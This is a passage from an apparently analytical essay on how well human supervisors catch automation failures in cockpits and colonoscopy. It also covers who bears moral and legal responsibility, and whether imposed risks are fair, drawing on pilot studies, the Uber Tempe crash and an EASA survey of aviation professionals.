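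Pilots' skill at scanning the instruments and handling the controls had lasted better than Bainbridge's account would suggest, and remained fairly good even in those who seldom practised it. But partial automation caused some trouble. During go-arounds flown by hand, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they followed the computer's steering guidance and left the engine power to an automatic system, but only 2 when they used neither.

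The pilots found it harder to keep track of the flight. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which normally works out the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and asked the pilots to navigate with older radio equipment. Only one of the 16 flew the arrival, approach and go-around without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading for the go-around. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, so their difficulty was working out where they were and what came next.

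Casner and colleagues then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would have warned of them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Avoided the error | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 stayed within 300 feet of their height | 13 of 16 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 stayed on their heading | 9 of 16 |
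| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 1 of 16 avoided a stall warning | 15 of 16 |

Across the three faults, pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases (98 per cent) but avoided the resulting error in only 15 (31 per cent). A supervisor who notices nearly every failure may still avoid far fewer than 80 per cent of the resulting errors.

These errors were not crashes, however. Most of the pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, although half of them set off at least three more. In a real cockpit, the warning system might have worked and a second pilot might have spoken up. Two pilots who each caught 55 per cent of failures would together catch about 80 per cent if their misses were independent. But two people looking at the same false reading will often make the same mistake.

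Pilots also erred at times by trusting automation too little. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it and ignored the computer's correct guidance. Telling them to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped.

The pilots also reported about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when it wasn't. Those whose thoughts wandered most made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Following the computer's work may keep pilots' skills from fading, or inattentive people may be worse pilots with or without automation. The study had no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown without automation, and 16 volunteers are too few to show which explanation is right.

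### Doctors who have worked with AI

Colonoscopies done with AI help to show whether people get worse at searching when a machine helps them. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI only advises, so the doctors aren't supervising a machine that acts by itself.

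*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI by 19 very experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

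A relative loss this large, about a fifth, would reduce the share of a machine's failures that a supervisor caught from 90 per cent to 71 per cent. In the invented example, that would make supervised automation more dangerous than the human crew.

It isn't clear that AI caused the fall, though. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and both the workload and the mix of patients may have affected the results. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but an observational study can't rule out other differences. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, and these adenomas matter more for cancer.

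Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the colonoscopies done with AI in the second period, compared with 28.4 per cent without AI a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), found no decline over three years at a centre with AI in half its examination rooms. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026), but it wasn't randomised either, and it included only one centre. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review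 of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. For now, it is reasonable to think that working with AI can weaken doctors' unaided skill, but not to conclude that it usually does.

### Whether people improve on the machine

Even a supervisor who has kept their skills may add little if they can't tell which of the machine's decisions to trust. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone. The shortfall is usually considered small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

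Whether people and an AI were more accurate together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they were right 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they were right only 69 per cent. People who were good at the task presumably knew better when to overrule the AI.

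Human supervision has limited use as a general safeguard. It works best when the person is better than the machine, but then the person could often do the job instead. When the machine is better, which is the usual reason for automating, the supervisor may make the results worse.

The problem persists with newer systems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use the model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, only slightly more than the 74 per cent scored by those with their usual resources, even though the model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the second group. But the researchers had written the model's instructions carefully, and, as with the written moral dilemmas, someone had already picked out the important facts.

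Vaccaro's averages don't carry over directly to a cockpit. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then decided each case. A pilot who watches a system for months and steps in once does a different job. The pilot could do worse than the people in the experiments because of inattention, or better because a gross failure is easier to spot than a fake review. An average also hides how serious each error is, which matters most for safety. A supervisor who prevented one crash but made a few routine decisions worse might save lives and still lower the system's average performance.

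### Four conditions for effective supervision

Sterz and colleagues try to say what a supervisor needs in order to reduce risk. They list four conditions, all of them necessary:

- **Causal power.** The supervisor can make a difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** The supervisor knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve.
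- **Self-control.** The supervisor can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires being alert and in their right mind.
- **Fitting intentions.** The supervisor wants to reduce the risk.

The conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome. They add the fourth because a racist who oversees university admissions could meet the first three and deliberately reject good candidates.

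How much a crew can do to correct the machine during an approach depends on the mistake it makes. The crew can order a go-around until very late if the machine wrongly continues towards the runway. If it wrongly starts a go-around close to the ground, they can cancel it but, as described earlier, may no longer be able to land from that approach. A veto that comes too late is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that makes no real difference. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to its crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured feelings rather than skill, but it suggests that a nominal veto may not make a crew feel involved.

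The crew also needs to know why the machine is acting. A light that shows only "go around" doesn't tell them whether the machine has detected a vehicle on the runway or misread the wind. At 300 feet they are 26 seconds from the ground and have no time for a long explanation, so the display should give the cause in a word or two. They should also know beforehand what the machine can't detect.

Human supervisors may do better still if they form their own opinion first. People who see a machine's answer tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues mention designs that hold the answer back until the person has judged the case. An airline could have the crew say at 1,000 feet whether the approach is stable, before the machine displays its estimate. Below 500 feet, a warning should appear at once because there is no longer time to wait.

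Staying attentive is easier on an approach than in the cruise, because the last few minutes are busy and well within Bainbridge's half-hour limit. The danger on an approach is automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a hazard because the machine gave no warning. The habit is hard to break because it is partly reasonable. If a system has been right on 5,000 approaches, a pilot who attends to something else usually loses nothing.

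Pilots nearly always want to land safely, but they also want to land on time and avoid trouble with the airline. Sterz and colleagues note that having to account for decisions can make people more careful, but can also discourage them from overriding a system if they must then file a report. An airline that asks for a report only when the crew overrules the machine gives the crew a reason to go along with it. The airline could instead review a random sample of all approaches, including those on which the crew agreed with the machine. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a stimulating job with some independence may make good intentions more likely, though no design can stop someone who means harm.

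Meeting the four conditions on paper doesn't show that a crew would catch 80 per cent of failures. An airline could test that in a simulator by having the machine fail without warning. The test needs few failures, as with the staged exceptions used to test a machine. If crews caught 14 in a row, the airline could be 95 per cent confident that they catch more than 80 per cent of failures of that kind. Crews expect trouble in a simulator, so the failures should be spread thinly among many normal approaches, which makes the test slow. The airline shouldn't speed it up by staging failures on real flights, because that would be dangerous and because, as Bainbridge warns, operators stop trusting a system that fails too often.

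### Judgement as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera think people should be careful about where they direct their attention. They treat judgement as a limited resource that hard decisions, fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. Their default is not to use an opaque system, whose users can't see how it reaches its outputs. They make an exception when working without the system would exhaust the judgement someone needs for more important decisions, and no colleague or more transparent system could take on the work.

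They imagine a commander who sees enemy forces gathering. She can handle this threat, but she could not also handle sabotage behind her lines or a second front. She might then let an opaque system launch interceptors at incoming missiles, and keep her own judgement for decisions that need it more.

A commander who refuses automation and insists on making every decision herself may make the important ones badly. But supervising the machine takes judgement too. Suppose she can make 20 careful decisions in an hour and 30 come up. If the machine needed no checking, she would have to hand over 10. If checking a decision takes half as much judgement as making it, she has to hand over 20, make 10 herself and check the other 20. If checking takes as much judgement as deciding, handing decisions over doesn't reduce her workload at all. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance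 worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

The idea of a single store of judgement is also a simplification. Psychologists once had a similar theory of willpower, and two large attempts to replicate its main effect, each across more than 20 laboratories, found almost no sign of it. Wood and Rebera don't need that theory, since nobody doubts that overload and lack of sleep make decisions worse. But their advice requires the commander to estimate how much judgement she has left, which nobody can measure.

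To prevent loss of skill, Wood and Rebera rely on people using the system sparingly. They picture a person's capacity for judgement as a meter that runs from 100 to 0, and say that anyone who has delegated should finish the day near 0, since otherwise they delegated more than they needed to. This is a poor rule for a pilot, because landing comes at the end of the flight, when a fault or a storm may demand the most judgement. A pilot should finish with some capacity to spare, just as airliners carry reserve fuel, even if that means delegating a little more than turns out to be necessary.

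Using the system sparingly also fails to protect a skill that people always delegate first. If the commander hands over missile defence whenever she is busy, she may lose that skill while keeping the others. Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure way to prevent this. They hope that self-reflection will help, and that people may get better at judging when to delegate. That skill is worth having, but it won't help a commander whose interceptor system breaks down. Regular practice would be a better answer, and commanders can do it on quiet days, when judgement isn't scarce.

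A more serious difficulty is that tired people are bad at judging how tired they are. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, the volunteers' attention and memory were as poor as after one or two nights without sleep, yet they rated themselves only slightly sleepy. Someone in that state would probably delegate too late, or wrongly decide that they could still supervise the machine.

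Wood and Rebera want superiors to step in when subordinates misjudge themselves. That may work in an army, if the superior is nearby and better rested, but an airline captain has no superior on board. Aviation regulators supplement pilots' self-assessment with limits on working hours that apply whether or not the pilots feel tired. An airline could similarly decide in advance that after a certain number of hours on duty, the crew must use the machine's help on the landing approach.

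But the machine then takes on more of the work just when the crew is least able to supervise it. If tired pilots in the invented example caught only half of the machine's failures, one failure in 10,000 flights would mean one crash in 20,000. To match a rested crew's rate of one crash in 50,000, the machine could fail at most once in 25,000 flights. An airline that brings in a machine because its crews are tired should therefore test it with tired crews.

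## Who answers for the decision and who must agree to the risk

Suppose an airline tests its go-around assistant with tired crews, and the assistant passes. One night it fails to order a necessary go-around, the tired crew doesn't notice, and the aircraft runs off the runway, killing several passengers. The crew relied on an assistant that their employer had told them to use, and the regulator had approved it before the airline bought it. The engineers trained it carefully and could not have predicted this mistake. Perhaps everyone did all that anyone could reasonably ask, but the families still want to know who is responsible.

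A responsibility gap exists when no person seems fairly responsible for a harm because a machine made the decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

### The argument for a gap

Set out in steps, the argument is:

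1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew enough to foresee it.
2. Learning machines sometimes cause harm that nobody could control or foresee to that degree.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

The first premise goes back to Aristotle, and Matthias added the second. People trace a washing machine's faults back to its makers because the makers specify everything it does. A learning system, however, develops responses that can surprise even the people who chose its goal and training data.

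Matthias left his readers to choose between accepting that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm and giving up the machines and their benefits. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the killing. He considered the programmers, the commander and the weapon itself, and concluded that none of them could fairly be blamed if the weapon chose to commit a war crime. His conclusion also needs the premise that it is wrong to use a machine that leaves a responsibility gap.

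One objection is that unforeseen harm is nothing new. The Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in flight twice in 1954 because of metal fatigue, which its designers had tested for but underestimated. If the designers weren't careless, nobody was to blame, even though no learning machine was involved. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think existing institutions can cope with such cases "deflationists", and those who think nobody can close the gap "fatalists". One sceptic, Daniel Tigard, argues that it is a mistake to demand someone to blame when nobody is a fitting target.

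Tigard may be right about blame, but the families want other things too. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes several possible responsibility gaps. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain it, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent the harm, or nobody willing to take responsibility for it.

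The law can close the payment gap without finding anyone at fault. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must compensate the family of a passenger killed on an international flight, up to a fixed amount, even if it did nothing wrong. Regulators can also make an organisation responsible for explaining accidents and correcting faults. So even if the gap argument succeeds, it may show only that nobody is to blame.

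### Tracing responsibility to the people who delegated

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, agrees that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when a machine does harm, but denies that this frees them from responsibility. A drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of a crash is still responsible, because he chose to drink and drive. Porter thinks we can also trace responsibility back to a decision to delegate, even one that was not negligent.

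In one of her examples, a woman called Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car. Trees cast striped shadows across the road, and the sensors are slow to detect a small child who runs out between parked cars. The car signals Jacinta to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and it hits and injures the child.

Porter divides the decision to delegate into three levels. Jacinta handed the driving to the car, regulators approved it for that use, and developers set its goal, chose its data, limited what it could do and tested it. Starting something doesn't by itself make a person responsible for everything that follows. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, isn't responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder. But people who delegate also authorise the machine to act in their place, so Porter concludes that its actions are as attributable to them as if they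 had acted personally.

"Attributable" here means that other people may fairly judge them for the harm, but could still decide they were not to blame. Porter says they must pass three tests to escape blame. They must not have been negligent. Their assessment of the risk must have included moral questions, such as whether the risk fell unfairly on certain people. And their purpose in delegating must have been good enough to justify the risk. Jacinta may fail the last test if she used the car only because it was convenient.

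The last test seems too strict. Suppose Jacinta's car injures one pedestrian every 20 million miles when it drives itself, and she would injure one every 5 million if she drove. She is going to the supermarket either way. If she would do nothing wrong by driving herself, it is odd to blame her for choosing a method four times as safe. Porter replies that being hurt by a machine that no human controls is a different kind of harm. That may be so, but most pedestrians would presumably prefer the car less likely to hit them. It would be fairer to compare delegating with what Jacinta would otherwise have done.

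People who delegate a task aren't always held responsible for the result. If Jacinta takes a taxi and its driver hits a child, few people would treat the injury as her act, even though she started the journey. The driver can answer for it. A self-driving car can't take on the driver's share of the responsibility, but that doesn't mean the share passes to Jacinta, who had little influence on how well the car detected children in striped shade.

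Porter's account is more convincing for developers, regulators and airlines, who have real influence over what a machine does and whether anyone uses it, than for a pilot whose airline requires the go-around assistant to be on. Porter leaves cases where delegation is less voluntary to future work, but by her own principle the airline, rather than the pilot, seems to have handed over the decision.

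### Control through reasons

Another reply is that people can control a machine without directing each of its actions. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), many writers agreed that people should keep some control over such systems but disagreed about what would make it meaningful. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions:

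- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that tracking depends on what the system would do if the reasons were different. If a go-around assistant breaks off a landing because there is a van on the runway, it would also have to let the landing continue if there were no van. Otherwise, it might order a go-around on every approach and be right only by accident when there is a van. Engineers can test for this in a simulator, as with the drone and its geofence.

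It is harder to say whose reasons count, and which ones. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons close to an action, such as an intention to brake now, from more general and distant ones, such as a wish to get home safely. A machine can follow the first kind perfectly and fail to serve the second. The Germanwings autopilot followed the co-pilot's setting exactly, against the interests of everyone else on board.

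*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also reports an argument that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to good reasons, and not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. On that view, the Germanwings aircraft was not under meaningful human control, even though a human had selected the altitude. That seems right, but it means engineers can't establish meaningful control by measurement alone, because someone first has to decide which reasons the system should follow.

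Feeling in control is not enough either, so *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines what drivers of partially automated cars report about their control with measures of their behaviour.

The tracing condition concerns people who understand the machine, and they may not be the people using it. Some Boeing staff, for instance, knew how MCAS worked on the 737 Max, but nobody had told the first crew to crash that it existed. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that if operators are not at fault, responsibility may move to designers who failed to understand the system properly.

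This account still has trouble with an isolated failure. Suppose a machine responds to the right reasons on 9,999 approaches out of 10,000 and causes a crash on the other one. People controlled the system fairly well in general, but it didn't respond to their reasons on the approach that ended in the crash. They can still be responsible if they understood that it would sometimes fail and chose to use it. But then they are responsible because they knowingly took a risk, whether or not they controlled what happened on that approach. This is close to Porter's view.

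### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher rejects the assumption that responsibility gaps are always bad. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and every option involves some wrong. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has to let one die. Whichever patient she saves, she may feel guilty and others may blame her.

People can deny that such a choice is tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or pass it on. Passing it on usually just moves the distress to someone else. Social media companies, for example, pay moderators to look at disturbing material so that users don't have to, and some moderators suffer for it. A machine presumably feels no distress, so delegating a tragic choice to one could spare everybody. But Danaher says this works only if people don't look for a human to blame for the machine's choice.

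He limits the argument to tragic choices and to machines that are reliable and take account of the conflicting values. He also warns against delegating so often that people lose the ability to make moral choices.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate lose none of their responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments and something goes wrong, he holds them as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when they could not have made it themselves without blame. He also thinks people often shouldn't be blamed for tragic choices in the first place.

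That last reply makes the machine less important, because if the doctor doesn't deserve blame, people should stop blaming her whether or not she uses one. The machine might still save her from distress, but that is a smaller benefit. Managers might also set a machine to favour patients who cost less to treat and then present the result as nobody's decision, a risk Danaher discusses under the name "agency laundering".

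His argument doesn't apply to most decisions about landing. Everyone on board wants the aircraft to land safely, so the crew's judgement and the machine's output can differ only on how to achieve that. If the machine's output is wrong, someone should find and correct the error. The argument fits better when a failing aircraft must hit one of two groups of people. Even then, excusing everyone from blame shouldn't deprive the victims' families of an explanation or compensation.

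### The moral crumple zone

People who are eager to close a responsibility gap may blame the human operator nearest to the accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls that operator a "moral crumple zone". The operator can absorb the blame and protect the machine's makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

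A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, supports Elish's idea but also shows its limits. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

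The remaining safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court gave her three years' probation.

Vasquez deserved some blame, since she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given one person a dull monitoring job that people are known to do badly, and had removed safeguards that might have made up for her inattention. Her fault doesn't reduce the blame that others deserved, and it is hard to justify prosecuting only the person with the least power over the system.

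### Responsibility must follow authority

Airline pilots risk becoming moral crumple zones too. Automation now makes many of the detailed decisions in flight and selects what pilots see on its displays. A captain may therefore have the legal right to decide but lack the knowledge, skill or time to use it.

Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, sees the same mismatch in US rules. Aerospace America (2026) reports her argument that section 91.3 lets pilots delegate authority to automation and take it back, but not delegate responsibility for the safe outcome. This applies even to a pilot who controls the aircraft remotely. She complains that most automated systems can't detect their own limits and signal that they need help. She wants systems that report what they are doing and why, and warn the crew before reaching their limits.

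Pritchett also points out that pilots are involved in every accident because they are on board. This makes them easy to blame even when they were trying to correct a fault that somebody else caused. The legal position is less one-sided than her summary suggests, though. Section 91.3 makes the captain responsible but doesn't rule out the responsibility of others, and families can also sue manufacturers and airlines.

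One proposed remedy would divide responsibility among everything in the cockpit that makes decisions, including the machines. But a machine can't apologise or pay compensation, and giving it part of the blame could let its makers avoid theirs. Pilots might also practise less if they had less to answer for. The alternative is to give pilots back enough control to justify holding them responsible, by designing cockpits that keep them involved and by letting them build up their skill gradually. This is a good remedy if pilots perform the task well. If a machine would do it much more safely, returning it to the pilots would lead to more deaths, and it would be better to move the responsibility away from them instead.

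Responsibility must therefore match authority. People should answer for a decision only to the extent that they could affect it, and anyone who has power over it must answer for how they use that power. The authority must be usable in practice, so a veto that comes too late doesn't count. This condition gives roughly these results for the four arrangements described earlier.

| Arrangement | Who should answer for a wrong go-around decision |
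|---|---|
| The machine advises | Mainly the crew, unless the advice misled them in a way they couldn't detect |
| The machine acts unless the crew vetoes | The crew for errors they had the time and information to correct; the airline, manufacturer and regulator for the rest |
| The machine acts and the crew cannot veto | The airline, manufacturer and regulator |
| The machine acts only if the crew cannot | The airline, manufacturer and regulator, including for wrongly judging the crew unfit |

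Blame can make pilots more careful only about things they can affect, so the objection that they will take less care if they know they won't be blamed applies only to those things. Punishing a captain for an error that no captain could have caught teaches the next captain nothing, and it gives the manufacturer less reason to correct the fault.

A better objection is that three organisations can each blame the other two. An airline and its suppliers should therefore agree in advance which of them will explain an accident and compensate the families. That organisation could then recover its costs from the others. The organisations should also record who chose the machine's threshold and why, because that choice affects every landing.

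### Acceptance and acceptability

Blame and compensation come after an accident, but people who might be hurt can also ask beforehand why they should have to bear the risk. Two answers are easy to confuse: that people do agree to the arrangement (acceptance) and that the arrangement is justified (acceptability).

People sometimes accept things that aren't acceptable. For decades, shoe shops used X-ray machines to show customers how their shoes fitted, and parents happily put their children's feet in them. People also reject things that are justified, such as a safe vaccine during an epidemic.

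Agreement can still help to justify a risk. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who agrees to it, but not on one who refuses. Agreement helps only if it is informed and the person has a reasonable alternative. An airline passenger who knows that a machine can order a go-around could choose another airline. If every airline installs the machine, the only alternative is not to fly, which is a poor option for someone who must cross an ocean for work. Most passengers also know very little about the automation on their flight. Airlines should at least tell them which decisions a machine can make without the crew's approval.

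People on the ground can't decline the risk at all, because they aren't the ones buying tickets. Suppose an airport has 100,000 landings a year, and its airlines install a machine that orders a go-around from every unstable approach. By the earlier figures, go-arounds would rise from one every three days to eleven a day. Passengers might gain because fewer aircraft would run off the runway. Residents beyond the runway would have many more aircraft climbing over their homes at full power, which would bring more noise and a small added risk of a crash.

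### When it is fair to impose a risk

Requiring every resident's consent would let one person close the airport. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tries to avoid this without treating consent as irrelevant. In his view, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right is overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits them. Drivers, for example, put each other at risk, but each gains from being able to drive. Porter quotes Hansson's point that the acceptability of a risk depends on "who exposes whom and with what intentions" as well as on the probability and severity of harm.

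A resident who never flies has a stronger complaint than a neighbour who often flies from the airport, because the neighbour benefits from the system that puts them both at risk. The airport could pay to insulate his house, vary the climb paths or limit the number of flights at night. Residents should also have a say in where the regulator sets the machine's threshold. Porter similarly wants regulators to include the people at risk, and mentions citizens' juries as one way to do so. British law also gives residents who never fly some protection, because an aircraft's owner must pay for the damage it does on the ground even if nobody was negligent.

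The main objection to Hansson's view is that "advantage" is too flexible. The neighbour eats imported fruit and may one day need a medicine that arrives by air. An airport could use such benefits to justify almost any number of flights over his house. But if he had to benefit from each flight, almost none would be permissible. A middle course is to consider only the proposed change and ask whether the machine, together with anything he receives in exchange, leaves him worse off than before. People can at least investigate that, although using this test means assuming that the existing flights were fair.

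Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind a decision. They compare people's complaints one at a time rather than adding them up. Suppose the machine reduces a regular passenger's yearly risk of death by two in a million and raises the neighbour's by one in ten million. Each passenger's complaint against going without the machine is then twenty times as large as the neighbour's complaint against using it, so the neighbour could not reasonably reject it on safety grounds alone. If the figures were swapped, he could reasonably reject it, however many passengers there were.

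The difficulty comes when an aircraft actually hits his house and he loses his life so that each passenger could be very slightly safer. Contractualists who count losses as they turn out will have to forbid nearly every risky activity, including ordinary driving. But if they count only the chances beforehand, they must allow practices that are almost certain to kill somebody, as long as nobody knows who. Counting the chances seems better here, because it treats each person's risk as a burden on them without making all flying wrong. But it is fair only if the risk is small for each person and doesn't always fall on people living in the same few streets.

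### What 231 aviation professionals thought

EASA has surveyed people in the industry about what they would accept. Berlenga gave them eight imaginary scenarios, including the go-around assistant. The survey was open for three weeks and closed in January 2024. EASA sent it to people already following its AI work and advertised it online. Respondents had to be aviation professionals with some connection to AI, and 231 gave valid replies. They rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each scenario from 1 to 7. Anyone who rated their acceptance 3 or lower was asked why.

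These people chose to take part, so they don't represent the industry. About 78 per cent were senior professionals and 76 per cent worked directly with AI. The published profile doesn't include the number of pilots, although everyone was asked to imagine being one in the go-around scenario.

Of the 188 people who rated their acceptance of the go-around assistant, 50 per cent leaned towards accepting it, 34 per cent leaned against and 16 per cent had no opinion. The average was 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint of 4. (Berlenga gives the midpoint as 3.5.) A larger share, 59 per cent, leaned towards trusting the assistant to be at least as safe as manual flying. Slightly different groups answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that some people thought the assistant was safe enough by this comparison and did not consider that sufficient reason to let it take over.

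The objectors' reasons support this reading. EASA divided their comments into 330 points. The need for human oversight was the most common, raised 49 times, even though the scenario already let the pilot override the machine. Perhaps the objectors doubted that a pilot could use the override in time. Accountability came next, raised 35 times. One respondent asked, "will the crew be exempt from AI system errors?" Another thought that a pilot might wisely continue an approach outside the limits, and that an automatic system would cause more go-arounds.

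The scenario about losing skills had the worst scores. It is set in 2035, when a machine keeps aircraft apart and human controllers practise in a simulator every three months, intervening about once a year and only in minor events. Then a cyberattack disables the machine in heavy traffic, and the controllers have to take over. In that situation, 32 per cent of respondents felt comfortable with their skills and 53 per cent felt uncomfortable. The most common request from those who objected was for regular manual practice.

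The acceptance question for this scenario is hard to interpret. People had to say whether they accepted that they were ready to work without the machine, and 49 per cent leaned against. They may have rejected the whole arrangement or only doubted their own skills. Many of them had probably never controlled traffic, so they were also guessing how it would feel.

In another scenario, a machine working alongside a human controller lets two aircraft get too close, without further consequences. Respondents had to choose one party as responsible for the failure and one as accountable.

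| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic service provider | 34% | 39% |
| Designer of the machine | 23% | 13% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 16% | 27% |
| Manufacturer of the machine | 15% | 15% |
| Human controller | 13% | 6% |

Few respondents held the human controller responsible. This fits the condition that responsibility should follow authority, because the machine in this scenario detected conflicts and acted on them by itself. But the survey didn't let respondents divide responsibility between the parties, and some wrote afterwards that it should be shared. Professionals who might one day work beside such a machine also have an interest in not being blamed for what it does. Respondents agreed far more on the need for clear rules, and 227 of the 231 said regulators should settle who is accountable.

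### What a survey can and cannot justify

Even a perfectly representative survey would measure only how many people accepted the go-around assistant, not whether it was acceptable. They might have accepted it for bad reasons or because they didn't understand it. A hidden software fault would be just as dangerous if 90 per cent had accepted the assistant.

Counting everyone who rejected at least one scenario can also make opposition look stronger than it is. In EASA's survey, 171 of the 231 respondents, or 74 per cent, rejected at least one of the eight scenarios. But if each person had only a 16 per cent chance of rejecting any given scenario, and the answers were independent, about 75 per cent would reject at least one. Respondents rejected most of the scenarios more often than that, so many of the rejections must have come from the same people. The 74 per cent figure is therefore a poor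 measure of how many people object to AI in aviation as a whole.

People's reasons for objecting are more useful than the number of people who object. If they say a pilot won't have time to override the machine, an airline can measure how long pilots take. If they ask who will be to blame, regulators can answer before the first flight. An objection that turns out to be true counts against the machine even if only one person raised it.

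Acceptance can also affect safety. Some respondents thought pilots might switch the go-around assistant off, and the designers of the F-16's ground-collision system had the same worry. A machine that would prevent ten accidents if every crew used it will prevent only about five if half of them switch it off. If crews do switch it off, the airline should find out why before ordering them to leave it on, because they may have noticed a fault that the tests missed.

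EASA's survey left out the people who bear most of the risk. EASA planned another survey of the general public, which would at least include passengers. But a majority of the public can't consent on behalf of the few people who live under the climb path. If 80 per cent of a country approved of the machine, those residents might all be in the other 20 per cent. The strength of their complaint would still depend on how much risk they bore and what they received in return.
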